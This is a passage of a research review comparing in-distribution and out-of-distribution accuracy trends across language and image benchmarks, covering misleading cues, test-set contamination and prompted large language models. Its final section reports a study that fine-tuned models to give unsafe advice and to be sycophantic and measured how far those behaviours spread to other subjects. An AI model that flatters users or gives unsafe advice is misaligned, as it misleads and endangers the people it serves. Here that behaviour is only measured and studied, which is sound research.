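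The toy model fits some of the plots better than others. With three labels, guessing is right a third of the time, so a V requires a cue that is right less often than that. The OOD accuracy at the bottom of the V estimates how often the cue is right. On WANLI, accuracy falls to about 20 percent, which would mean the cue is clearly misleading. On ANLI, the bottom is about 28 percent, which would mean the cue is only slightly worse than useless. The toy model fits AdvCivil badly. No combination of s and t gives an ID accuracy of 10 percent in a balanced two-label task, so the low-ID end of that plot needs another explanation, such as a change in how often models answer "benign".

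Scoring cue-consistent and cue-breaking examples separately during training would test this mechanism. In the toy model, accuracy on cue-consistent examples rises from 50 to 100 percent and stays there, while accuracy on cue-breaking examples falls from 50 to 0 percent and then returns to 50. OOD accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the share of each type in the test set. If 30 percent of the examples are cue-consistent, OOD accuracy is 30 percent at the turning point and 65 percent at the end, as in the first OOD set above.

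Real inference data need to be split into four groups, because a model that simply answers "entailment" more often would also lose accuracy on the overlapping pairs that are not entailments.

| Group of examples | If the model relies more on overlap | If it answers "entailment" more often |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap, entailment | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
| High overlap, not entailment | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
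| Low overlap, entailment | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| Low overlap, not entailment | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |

Only the low-overlap pairs can distinguish the two explanations, and HANS has none. A team could take them from MNLI's held-out data, WANLI and ANLI. ContractNLI is less suitable because a long contract probably contains most of the words of any hypothesis. The team would have to define the groups before seeing the scores. Salaudeen and colleagues found large reversed subsets of OOD data by searching for them, which shows that reversals exist but not that a particular cue causes them.

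The scoring has to start within the first epoch, at the same ten points that Yuan and colleagues used, because the falling arm may be over by the end of that epoch. If accuracy on all four groups drops together along that arm, word overlap is not the cause. If the pattern matches the middle column, the team should retrain with the 727 MNLI counterexamples removed, and again with several thousand added. If word overlap is the cause, removing counterexamples should make the rising arm shrink or start later, and adding them should make the falling arm shrink.

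## Do language tasks differ from image classification?

Misleading cues occur in images as well as text. A bird classifier can rely on the background of a photograph, much as a natural language inference model can rely on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. If such cues make trends nonlinear or reverse them in language, they should do the same in images. Early image studies repeatedly reported near-perfect linear trends, but later ones tested more kinds of shift and found more varied patterns.

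### Image studies that found other shapes

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, formed 172 dataset pairs from 36 public image datasets and fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks. The networks had nine designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, and trained on the full ID dataset or on only 100 or 10 images per class. The plots showed four patterns:

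- a rising line, on only some of the pairs
- a vertical line, usually where ID accuracy was close to 100 percent
- a flat line near zero OOD accuracy, where nothing the networks had learned carried over
- a cloud with no clear trend

No plot showed a falling trend. Wenzel and colleagues write, "We did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness". They allow that trade-offs may exist, but suspect they are uncommon in test sets that weren't chosen adversarially.

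Some of the vertical lines may come from the choice of axes. Wenzel and colleagues plotted plain accuracies, which squeeze the best models together. If three networks have ID accuracies of 98, 99 and 99.5 percent and follow an exact probit line with slope 1 and intercept −1.8, their OOD accuracies are 60, 70 and 78 percent. OOD accuracy rises 18 points while ID accuracy rises only 1.5, which looks vertical on plain axes. Wenzel and colleagues considered a related explanation, that the ID test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. They rejected it because the same networks should then have done best on every OOD set, but the ranking looked largely random from one dataset pair to the next.

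Averaging removes nearly all of this variety. Wenzel and colleagues publish the average ID and OOD error for each of the nine designs, and the correlation calculated from these averages is 0.95. The same calculation for the 19 language models in GLUE-X gave about 0.96. The averages in both fields fall close to a line, even though Wenzel and colleagues found clouds of points and flat lines in individual pairs, and the trends for paraphrase tasks in GLUE-X are loose.

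The study also found that average accuracy on other OOD datasets predicted accuracy on a new one better than ID accuracy did. If this also holds for text, the company with a dozen sentiment models should test them on labelled movie reviews as well as product reviews before choosing one for tweets.

### Curves from a change of mixture

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied a shift in which the kinds of image stay the same and only their proportions change. In one dataset, most training cats are indoors and most training dogs outdoors. These are the majority group, and outdoor cats and indoor dogs are the minority. The ID data are 90 percent majority and the OOD data are half and half, so

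ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

Suppose one network scores 80% on the majority and 60% on the minority, and another scores 90% and 40%. ID accuracy rises from 78% to 85%, while OOD accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. If the second network had scored 55% on the minority, OOD accuracy would have risen to 72.5%, even though minority accuracy would still have fallen. OOD accuracy falls only when minority accuracy drops by more than majority accuracy rises.

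Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets. Three had a cue like the indoor background, and the other three had only a rare group. Accuracy on the majority and minority groups, plotted against each other, formed an upward-bending curve, which they call a moon shape. Switching to the probit scale straightened the curve only on the three datasets without a cue.

They then varied the strength of the cue in a set of 10,000 training images, keeping the size of each class and the number of images with each cue value fixed. A stronger cue produced a sharper bend. This is better evidence that cues cause bends than the BOSS plots provide, because nobody varied the cue there. But the mechanism may differ from the one Yuan and colleagues propose. The curve also appeared among models that had all trained for the same number of epochs, so it does not require models to be at different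 stages of learning.

The cue also affected the method that predicts OOD accuracy from how often models agree. Models that share a cue make the same mistakes, so they agreed more often than they were correct, and the predictions were too high. A company that used agreement rates to estimate accuracy on its unlabelled tweets could overestimate it for the same reason.

### A reversal by selection

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, built an image test set on which in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are negatively correlated. For each image, they measured how often networks classified it correctly as their overall accuracy improved, and found that more accurate networks did worse on some images.

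To build the set, they took test images from CINIC-10 and kept only those that a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, classified correctly. This removed most of the wrongly labelled images. They then ranked the rest by how much worse several ResNet-18 networks did on them as the networks improved overall, and took the worst 100 from each of the ten classes. Accuracy on the resulting set, CIFAR-10-Neg, falls by about 20 points as CIFAR-10 accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, shows the same fall.

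Scores instead rise on both sets for networks pretrained on ImageNet. The rise means little for CLIP, because the filter guarantees it a perfect score on CIFAR-10-Neg when fully fine-tuned. It is more informative for the other networks, but their pretraining data may have included some of the test pictures, since CINIC-10 takes many of its pictures from ImageNet. CIFAR-10-Neg is therefore an imperfect counterpart to AdvCivil, where pretrained models show the fall. Pretraining does not always remove a bend, as Liang and colleagues found their curve in both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch.

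### Matching the shapes

The table gives an example of each shape from each field. Teney and colleagues name the example pairs for three of the patterns that Wenzel and colleagues describe.

| Shape | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | SQuAD to New York Times articles |
| Slow-then-fast rise | Cats and dogs, 90/10 mixture to 50/50 | SQuAD to SearchQA |
| V shape | Partial: minority against majority accuracy, with a cue | MNLI to WANLI |
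| Inverse correlation | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10-Neg, without pretraining | Civil Comments to AdvCivil |
| Vertical line | PACS, sketches to photographs | MNLI to HANS, BERT with different seeds |
| Flat at low OOD accuracy | DomainNet, infographics to quick drawings | Partial: MNLI to HANS, two models without pretraining |
| No clear trend | Terra Incognita, one wildlife camera site to another | None in BOSS or GLUE-X |

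The flat pattern looks different in text partly because of the number of labels. DomainNet has 345 classes, so a network that transfers nothing has an accuracy near zero. For a natural language inference model, accuracy in that case is still about a third or a half, depending on whether the test has three labels or two.

Of the shapes, the V has the weakest counterpart in image classification. Liang and colleagues report a turning point between a falling and a rising stretch, but their plot shows one group's accuracy against the other's. OOD accuracy averages the two, so it need not fall at all, as in the worked example.

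### Frozen features

Results for linear probing, which trains only the final layer of a pretrained model, also seem to differ between language and images. In GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues found that linear probing on MNLI did worse than full fine-tuning both in and out of distribution. In images, Kumar and colleagues had reported that full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and do worse than linear probing out of distribution.

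If a probe has lower ID and OOD accuracy than the fine-tuned model, it lies further down a rising trend on an ID-OOD plot. If it has lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy, it lies above and to the left of the fine-tuned model, so the line through the two points slopes downward.

Language and image results differ less when the amount of training data is equal. When Wenzel and colleagues trained on full datasets, fine-tuning the whole network was better on most image tasks, which agrees with the MNLI result. With 10 images per class, training only the final layer (linear probing) was better on 40 percent of tasks. GLUE-X used a large training set for its comparison, so a fair test of the difference would run linear probes on MNLI with a few dozen examples.

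There is still a plausible reason for probes to do badly on inference. ImageNet pretraining already teaches a network to separate kinds of objects, and a final layer can often reuse those features. Pretraining on text trains a model to predict words, and a single layer probably has more difficulty using the resulting features to tell whether one sentence follows from another. That would be a property of inference more than of language in general. Freezing the features also doesn't reliably prevent a trade-off in images. On the bird photographs in Waterbirds, Teney and colleagues found the inverse pattern both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning.

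### How researchers build the test sets

Liang and colleagues point out that the first reports of a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance used test sets that closely repeated the original collection procedure, such as ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1. Most text benchmarks instead pair datasets that different teams built for different purposes. Language tasks and image classification look much more alike when studies are grouped by how their test sets were made.

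| Origin of the OOD test set | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the original procedure | Lines (ImageNet-V2, CIFAR-10.2) | Lines (new SQuAD test sets) |
| Existing data, not chosen for difficulty | Lines on some pairs, no reversals (Wenzel and colleagues) | Lines on most tasks, no reversals (GLUE-X) |
| Chosen or built to be hard | Reversal (CIFAR-10-Neg) | Lines, bends, Vs and one reversal (BOSS) |

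The middle row describes plots that pool many finished models, so reversals like those Teney and colleagues found could still occur within single networks.

The first row is the cleanest comparison. The linear fits for the new SQuAD test sets are nearly as tight as those for images, except on Reddit and Amazon. Two datasets don't need to share the same collection procedure to produce a linear fit, since Few-NERD to CoNLL also gives one despite separate sources and different label definitions.

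Linear correlations may also look more common than they are because, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue, most leading OOD benchmarks leave intact the misleading cues that models learn in training. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that had learned to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays partly from the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model would still score well on a test set in which the treated patients have tubes. The image datasets in the audit by Salaudeen and colleagues came from the benchmark collections DomainBed and WILDS. They also applied their framework to Civil Comments and concluded that such cues are a concern in text as well.

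Their audit found strong positive correlations on most datasets, whereas Wenzel and colleagues found linear trends on only some pairs. The two results are compatible if the studies used different standards, since points that trend upwards can be strongly correlated without looking like a line.

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers testing robustness to cues prefer benchmarks where ID and OOD accuracy do not follow a line. This is sensible for that purpose, but it would make image benchmarks more like BOSS, and we could then infer even less about how often lines occur from counting the patterns in them. Two newer papers raise related doubts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examines whether OOD tests in question answering expose the models' documented failures. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) varies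 how the mix of labels differs between data sources. In its tests, worst-group OOD accuracy closely followed the size of the shift but had no strong relation to the ID figure. The second finding is based on five runs, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

### How much belongs to language

Difficulty alone does not explain the V-shaped trends in BOSS. If it did, some of the hardest pairs among the 172 that Wenzel and colleagues tested should show falling trends, but none does. Those pairs show flat lines or scattered clouds of points.

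The choice of models is a more likely explanation for the difference. In BOSS's V-shaped pattern, OOD performance falls as ID performance rises among barely trained models. Wenzel and colleagues included some weak networks by training on few images, but they chose training settings that included the best ones for each network design, so their plots could miss a fall early in training. Model size may also matter differently for language and images. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), an image benchmark, larger versions of one network do better out of distribution. However, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy is −0.36 after controlling for ID accuracy, so size gives no extra robustness there. Liu and colleagues found that larger BERT models were more robust in sentiment analysis, but not in natural language inference.

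The number of models and the choice of scale explain less of the difference. Yuan and colleagues' plots also contain many points, and neither a change of scale nor a constant rate of label disagreement can turn a rising line into a V.

Two features do seem specific to language. Image networks usually resize every picture to a standard size, but a text model may train on sentences and be tested on paragraphs, as with SST-2 and IMDb, where the trend is flat. Natural language inference also asks about the relation between two texts, so a cue such as word overlap can work even when neither text is misleading by itself.

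Most of the visible difference between the fields therefore comes from how researchers choose test sets and models. The main possible exception is the V-shaped pattern in natural language inference. Researchers could test this exception by scoring image networks ten times during their first epoch, on pairs that Wenzel and colleagues used. If Vs appeared, they would not be specific to language. If the early points rose or stayed flat, the case that the V is a property of inference would be considerably stronger.

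## Do the shapes hold for large language models?

Most of the plots so far come from models fine-tuned on a labelled dataset. Many companies now skip fine-tuning and instead give a general-purpose large language model an instruction, such as "Decide whether this tweet is positive, neutral or negative". An ID-OOD plot is harder to interpret for such a model, because nobody can be sure which data are similar to its training data.

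### What counts as in-distribution

For a T5 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, the training set determines which score goes on the horizontal axis as ID performance. A prompted model has no labelled training set, so its score on Amazon reviews is only nominally an ID score. Yuan and colleagues, who also tested large language models on BOSS, write that it is ambiguous which datasets are OOD for a model pretrained on huge collections of public text. The only shift they regard as confirmed is to data that appeared after the developers had collected the pretraining text. GPT-3 wrote the text in two of their test sets, ToxiGen and WANLI, so that text may be more familiar to a later GPT model than product reviews are.

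The examples in a prompt don't define what is in-distribution for a model either, at least outside question answering. Yuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo with examples from the ID dataset, and then with examples from the OOD dataset's own training data. On the eight OOD sets outside question answering where they could compare the two, the scores differed by at most 2.2 points. In question answering, the OOD examples gave higher scores than the ID examples, by 3.5 points on AdversarialQA and 6.3 on NewsQA.

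### Test sets in the pretraining text

The pretraining text may also contain the test sets, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of an OOD test set and would get a share a of the other examples right. Its measured accuracy is

m + (1 − m)a

With a = 0.5 and m = 0.2, the model scores 60 percent instead of 50 and appears to have ten points of effective robustness. Newer models tend to have both more pretraining text and higher ID scores. If contamination increases with them, the right-hand end of a plot bends upwards, making a straight line look like a slow-then-fast rise.

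Test inputs do appear in pretraining text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), researchers searched C4, the web collection Google used to pretrain T5, for exact copies of the test inputs in GLUE. They found from under 2 percent to over 50 percent of the inputs, depending on the task. They did not find that the labels had also entered C4 through websites hosting the datasets. An input without its label reveals little, though they warn that it can still make results misleading when models are tested without fine-tuning.

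Labels can also get into training data by other routes. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching internet-sized text collections, traced contaminated items from newer benchmarks to online quizzes that reuse the questions, blogs and papers that quote an item as an example, and the web pages the benchmark came from. Most of the contaminated items appeared with both question and answer word for word.

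Test text found in the pretraining data may not have raised a model's score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counted a test example as contaminated if more than a set share of its tokens lay in eight-token runs that also occur in the pretraining text. It then compared the score on the whole test set with the score on the clean part. At low thresholds, much of SQuAD counted as contaminated, but the contamination brought no gain in performance. That makes sense because SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and a copy of the passage does not include the question.

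The same method gives a similar answer for natural language inference. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), researchers applied it to two models they had trained from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. HANS had almost no overlap with the pretraining text. Large parts of MNLI and SNLI overlapped at low thresholds, but this had no effect on performance. Nearly every ANLI example shared at least one eight-token run with the pretraining text, and the estimated gain was too erratic to interpret. The paper concludes that contamination does not explain high scores on inference benchmarks. The evidence is good for those two models, but outsiders can't repeat the check on a model whose developer keeps the pretraining text private. A search for eight-token runs also misses paraphrases.

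Researchers who know a model's pretraining text can skip tasks and measure how well the model predicts new text. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), a model's loss (its prediction error) on ID text predicted its loss on an OOD set of code better than measurements of its internal geometry did. So ID loss remains informative there, but this does not show that the relationship is linear.

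### Prompted models on BOSS

The BOSS comparison dates from 2023 and its models are outdated, but it is still a clear example of prompted models departing from the trend for fine-tuned models. The table compares gpt-3.5-turbo, which got an instruction and no examples, with the fine-tuned reference model that Yuan and colleagues used. Each cell gives the ID score, then the OOD score.

| Dataset pair | Fine-tuned model | gpt-3.5-turbo |
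|---|---|---|
| Amazon to DynaSent | 90.94, 47.38 | 85.63, 74.46 |
| Civil Comments to AdvCivil | 88.63, 50.67 | 76.10, 80.57 |
| Civil Comments to Implicit Hate | 88.63, 62.29 | 76.10, 52.69 |
| MNLI to ANLI | 89.40, 36.19 | 68.78, 46.84 |
| MNLI to WANLI | 89.40, 63.32 | 68.78, 48.95 |
| Few-NERD to CoNLL | 79.89, 69.10 | 36.53, 51.36 |
| SQuAD to NewsQA | 93.14, 63.77 | 81.21, 47.68 |
| SQuAD to SearchQA | 93.14, 37.47 | 81.21, 64.38 |

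The fine-tuned model scored higher than gpt-3.5-turbo on all five ID sets, but gpt-3.5-turbo scored higher on eight of the 15 OOD sets. Fine-tuned models that score higher on Amazon also tend to score higher on DynaSent, so one with 85.63 on Amazon should score no more than 47.38 on DynaSent. With prompting, gpt-3.5-turbo scored at least 27 points more than that. If contamination alone explained the difference, and gpt-3.5-turbo were otherwise no better than the fine-tuned model, it would have to have memorised about half of the DynaSent test set.

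A prompted model can lie above the trend even when it scores lower than a fine-tuned model on both the ID and OOD tests. On CoNLL, which tests recognition of names in news text, gpt-3.5-turbo scored about 51, almost 18 points below the fine-tuned model. But its ID score was only 36.53, and a line from the origin through the fine-tuned model's scores predicts about 32 on CoNLL at that ID score. The same calculation is not possible for natural language inference, because the turning point of the V-shaped trend for fine-tuned models is unknown.

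On Civil Comments, prompted gpt-3.5-turbo scored 76.10, well below the roughly 92 that always answering "benign" would score. But it recognised the altered insults in AdvCivil, where it scored 80.57. By the earlier estimate of the label mix, a classifier that ignored the text and scored 76 on Civil Comments would score only about 31 on AdvCivil.

A single prompted model gives only one point, which can't show a pattern. Yuan and colleagues tested five models without fine-tuning, and the correlation between Amazon and DynaSent scores across the five, calculated from their results, is −0.11. Five points are too few to rule out a trend, but they certainly don't follow the line for fine-tuned models. If the company with a dozen sentiment models fitted a line to fine-tuned models, it could badly underestimate a prompted one. Liu and colleagues found no robustness advantage for the prompted models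 in their comparison, so the company can't assume one either.

### Fine-tuned models up to 13 billion parameters

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from papers published between 2020 and 2022. They fine-tuned 19 models, from T5-small (60 million parameters) to OPT-13B, on the training sets and averaged three runs of each. On 14 of the pairs with an OOD test set, at least one model scored over 90 percent in distribution and lost no more than three points out of distribution. They advise against using those 14 pairs for further robustness research.

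For each pair, they list the model whose OOD score is highest relative to its ID score. The table gives some of these cases, with F1 for question answering and accuracy for the other tasks. Two of the test sets are new here, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and DNLI (inference pairs from dialogue).

| Dataset pair | Best model | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA to SQuAD | T5-large | 21.78 | 87.92 |
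| Natural Questions to SQuAD | T5-11B | 71.64 | 88.83 |
| MNLI to HANS (lexical overlap part) | DeBERTa-v3-base | 89.66 | 98.48 |
| IMDb to Amazon | RoBERTa-large | 92.43 | 94.89 |
| MNLI to SNLI | T5-11B | 91.46 | 90.16 |
| SQuAD to TriviaQA | OPT-13B | 91.33 | 83.56 |
| SNLI to DNLI | T5-large | 91.20 | 60.35 |
| SQuAD to SearchQA | OPT-2.7B | 91.56 | 59.94 |
| QQP to PAWS | T5-11B | 92.11 | 50.81 |

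In the first four rows, the OOD score exceeds the ID score, so these models lie above the diagonal. In question answering, the most likely reason is that SQuAD is easier than the training set. Calderon and colleagues separate this difference in difficulty from the effect of the shift. The NewsQA row is suspicious, though. T5-large scored only 21.78 on NewsQA after training on it, while OPT-6.7B scored 60.33, which suggests a problem with how T5 handled the dataset. The row for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, is more credible.

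HANS contains both kinds of result. Among models with at least 85 percent ID accuracy, the best score on its lexical-overlap part was 98.9, but the best scores on its other two parts were 71.2 and 70.3. An ID-OOD plot for HANS as a whole would average one solved part with two unsolved ones. This can happen because models learn the kinds of exception that their training data contain, as Tu and colleagues found. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues report that a T5-11B trained on WANLI, which targets difficult patterns in MNLI, did not fail on any part of HANS, though its ID accuracy was only 78.3.

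Each row shows the best of 19 models, so the remaining drops are strong evidence that those shifts are still hard for models of this size. The evidence that a pair is solved is weaker, since one good model is enough to meet the criterion. Solved pairs also provide little evidence about shape, because the good models' points are all close together in the top right corner.

No question-answering model scored over 90 in distribution and kept a similar score out of distribution. But on SearchQA, OPT-2.7B scored 22 points higher than BOSS's fine-tuned T5, despite a slightly lower SQuAD score. Differences in how the two teams prepared SearchQA could explain part of the gap. If the gap is real, the choice of pretrained model matters as much for SQuAD and SearchQA as the whole bend that Yuan and colleagues found.

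Researchers still use many of these datasets. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026), a study of small models that learn from larger ones, tests MNLI models on HANS and SNLI, and SST-2 models on tweets, product reviews, Yelp and financial news. By Gupta and colleagues' criterion, the shifts from MNLI to SNLI and from SST-2 to Yelp were already solved, so we learn little about a current model from a good score on either.

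### Does robustness on one test set carry over to another?

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a model that lies above the trend on one OOD set also lies above it on others, using natural language inference. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion), on 32, 64 or 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI. During training, they repeatedly scored every model on the ID set and seven OOD sets. They removed all neutral examples, so guessing scores 50 percent.

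Two OOD scores usually rise together because the model is getting better at the task. Partial correlation removes this shared cause. For each OOD set, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the OOD score from the ID score, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score at every checkpoint. They correlated these differences between pairs of OOD sets. Each difference is the model's effective robustness at that checkpoint, measured against its own training run.

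If the fitted curves are straight lines, there is a formula. Write r₁₂ for the ordinary correlation between the two OOD scores, and r₁ and r₂ for their correlations with the ID score. Then

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If both OOD scores correlate at 0.9 with the ID score and at 0.75 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for the ID score is (0.75 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.32. The two scores rise together, but when the model does better on one set than expected from its ID score, it tends to do worse than expected on the other.

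Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in the partial correlations. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not get stronger with model size, and they did not differ much between MNLI and SNLI training. Straight-line and curved regressions gave similar results. Effective robustness on HANS therefore does not reliably predict effective robustness on ANLI, and testing on a single OOD set is not enough to tell whether a model is robust.

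Their published accuracies also show the ID-OOD relationship directly. The next table gives the accuracies of the largest model in each family after training on MNLI, averaged over three runs. SciTail consists of inference pairs made from science exam questions.

| Model | Training examples | MNLI (ID) | ANLI | PAWS | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 32 | 68.2 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 57.5 |
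| OPT 30B | 64 | 82.9 | 52.9 | 48.7 | 63.1 |
| OPT 30B | 128 | 89.0 | 53.0 | 48.6 | 74.7 |
| OLMo2 32B | 32 | 70.6 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| OLMo2 32B | 64 | 82.5 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 55.5 |
| OLMo2 32B | 128 | 87.4 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 53.7 |

From MNLI to ANLI, OPT's trend is flat and near chance, while OLMo2's rises with a slope of about 0.6. On SciTail the pattern reverses, with OPT rising and OLMo2 staying roughly flat. Runs varied by up to 12.5 points either way on MNLI for OLMo2, so the small falls in the table may be noise. The gap between the families on ANLI is less likely to be noise, at about 15 points for nearly equal MNLI scores. Both families have the same task, training set and test set here, so none of these can explain why one trend is flat and the other rises.

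Neither model shows the V-shaped pattern that BOSS reports for this pair. The comparison is inexact because BOSS kept the neutral label and included models that had barely learned the task, with MNLI scores near 30.

The following correlations between MNLI accuracy and OOD accuracy were calculated by pooling the published averages for all seven models, each trained on 128 MNLI examples.

| OOD set | r |
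|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.97 |
| RTE | 0.95 |
| HANS | 0.75 |
| SciTail | 0.55 |
| ANLI | 0.27 |
| WNLI | 0.13 |
| PAWS | −0.15 |

With only seven models, any correlation below about 0.75 could be due to chance. The two ordinary entailment sets show strong rising trends, while two of the three adversarial sets, ANLI and PAWS, show none. People who argue that the relationship is linear would expect this pattern.

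Contamination might explain some of OLMo2's advantage on ANLI. Boglioni and colleagues ran two kinds of test for it. The results were inconclusive in most cases, although the models had clearly not memorised the test sets outright.

### Rates of behaviour instead of accuracy

The tightest lines for recent language models come from a different kind of score, which measures how often a model shows a bad behaviour. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on examples of bad behaviour in one subject, such as unsafe medical advice, and measured how often the behaviour appeared in other subjects, such as home repair. The behaviours were unsafe advice and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever the user believes. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B.

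Another language model, acting as judge, reads each answer and decides whether it shows the behaviour. The behaviour rate is the share of answers that do. Mukherjee and colleagues add half an answer to the count, so that rates of 0 and 100 percent have finite probit values, and then fit

probit(OOD rate) = α + β × probit(ID rate)

For example, if α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50 percent of the time should give unsafe repair advice about 31 percent of the time. If it gives unsafe medical answers 98 percent of the time, it should give unsafe repair advice about 77 percent of the time.

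They fitted a line to each of 14 pairs of subjects, pooling all five models and many training settings, and R² was at least 0.9 in every fit. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values) mostly moved models along the same line, as Miller and colleagues had found for image classifiers.

The lines are less reliable for a model that was not used to fit them. Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four and predicted the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, and a typical prediction missed by about ten percentage points. OLMo-3 was the main exception, with a slope of 0.16 from extreme-sports advice to medical advice, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

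For unsafe advice, the slope did depend on which layers they trained. The slope from medical advice to home repair was 0.63 when they updated only the three layers nearest the input and 0.37 when they updated only the three nearest the output. It was lower for the output layers in all ten pairs. Among runs that gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training subject, the OOD rate was a median of 28 points lower with the output layers trained than with the input layers trained, at nearly equal ID rates. At low ID rates the difference was close to zero. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made no difference, and the points lay near the diagonal. Pooling runs with different layers trained would therefore produce a fan of points for unsafe advice and a line for sycophancy.

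Behaviour rates differ from accuracy in ways that make a linear relationship more likely. A misleading cue can lower accuracy on new data, but a behaviour rate has no answer key that could reverse between subjects, because the judge looks for the same kind of behaviour in all of them. For example, training a model to give reckless medical advice is unlikely to make its repair advice more careful. The rates also run from almost 0 to almost 100 percent, so the line is fitted over a wide range. Unlike with accuracy, a point above the line is a bad result, because it means that more of the unwanted behaviour has spread.

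The rate of unsafe answers also depends on the criteria used to judge them. Of 547,156 answers, 25.4 percent were unsafe by the team's own criteria, but only 4.3 percent were by an older set from other researchers. The linear trends held when the criteria changed, with R² between about 0.90 and 0.97 and similar slopes, so the shape seems more dependable than the rates.

To check the pattern on an ordinary task, Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 2,048 SQuAD questions, again training only a few layers at a time. They tested it on the four SQuAD Shifts sets and on XQuAD, which has SQuAD questions translated into other languages. Sixteen of the 22 fits had an R² of at least 0.9, and the slope was again lower when the trained layers were closer to the output.

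This result supports the straight-line view for question answering, with two reservations. First, the study varied the model's quality by changing the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, and the highest rates may have damaged the model. A damaged model does badly on every test, which helps to produce a rising line. Second, Miller, Krauth and colleagues had already found lines on the same four SQuAD Shifts sets in 2020. A harder test would be to run the same models on SearchQA, where Yuan and colleagues found their sharpest bend, and plot the scores on both scales.
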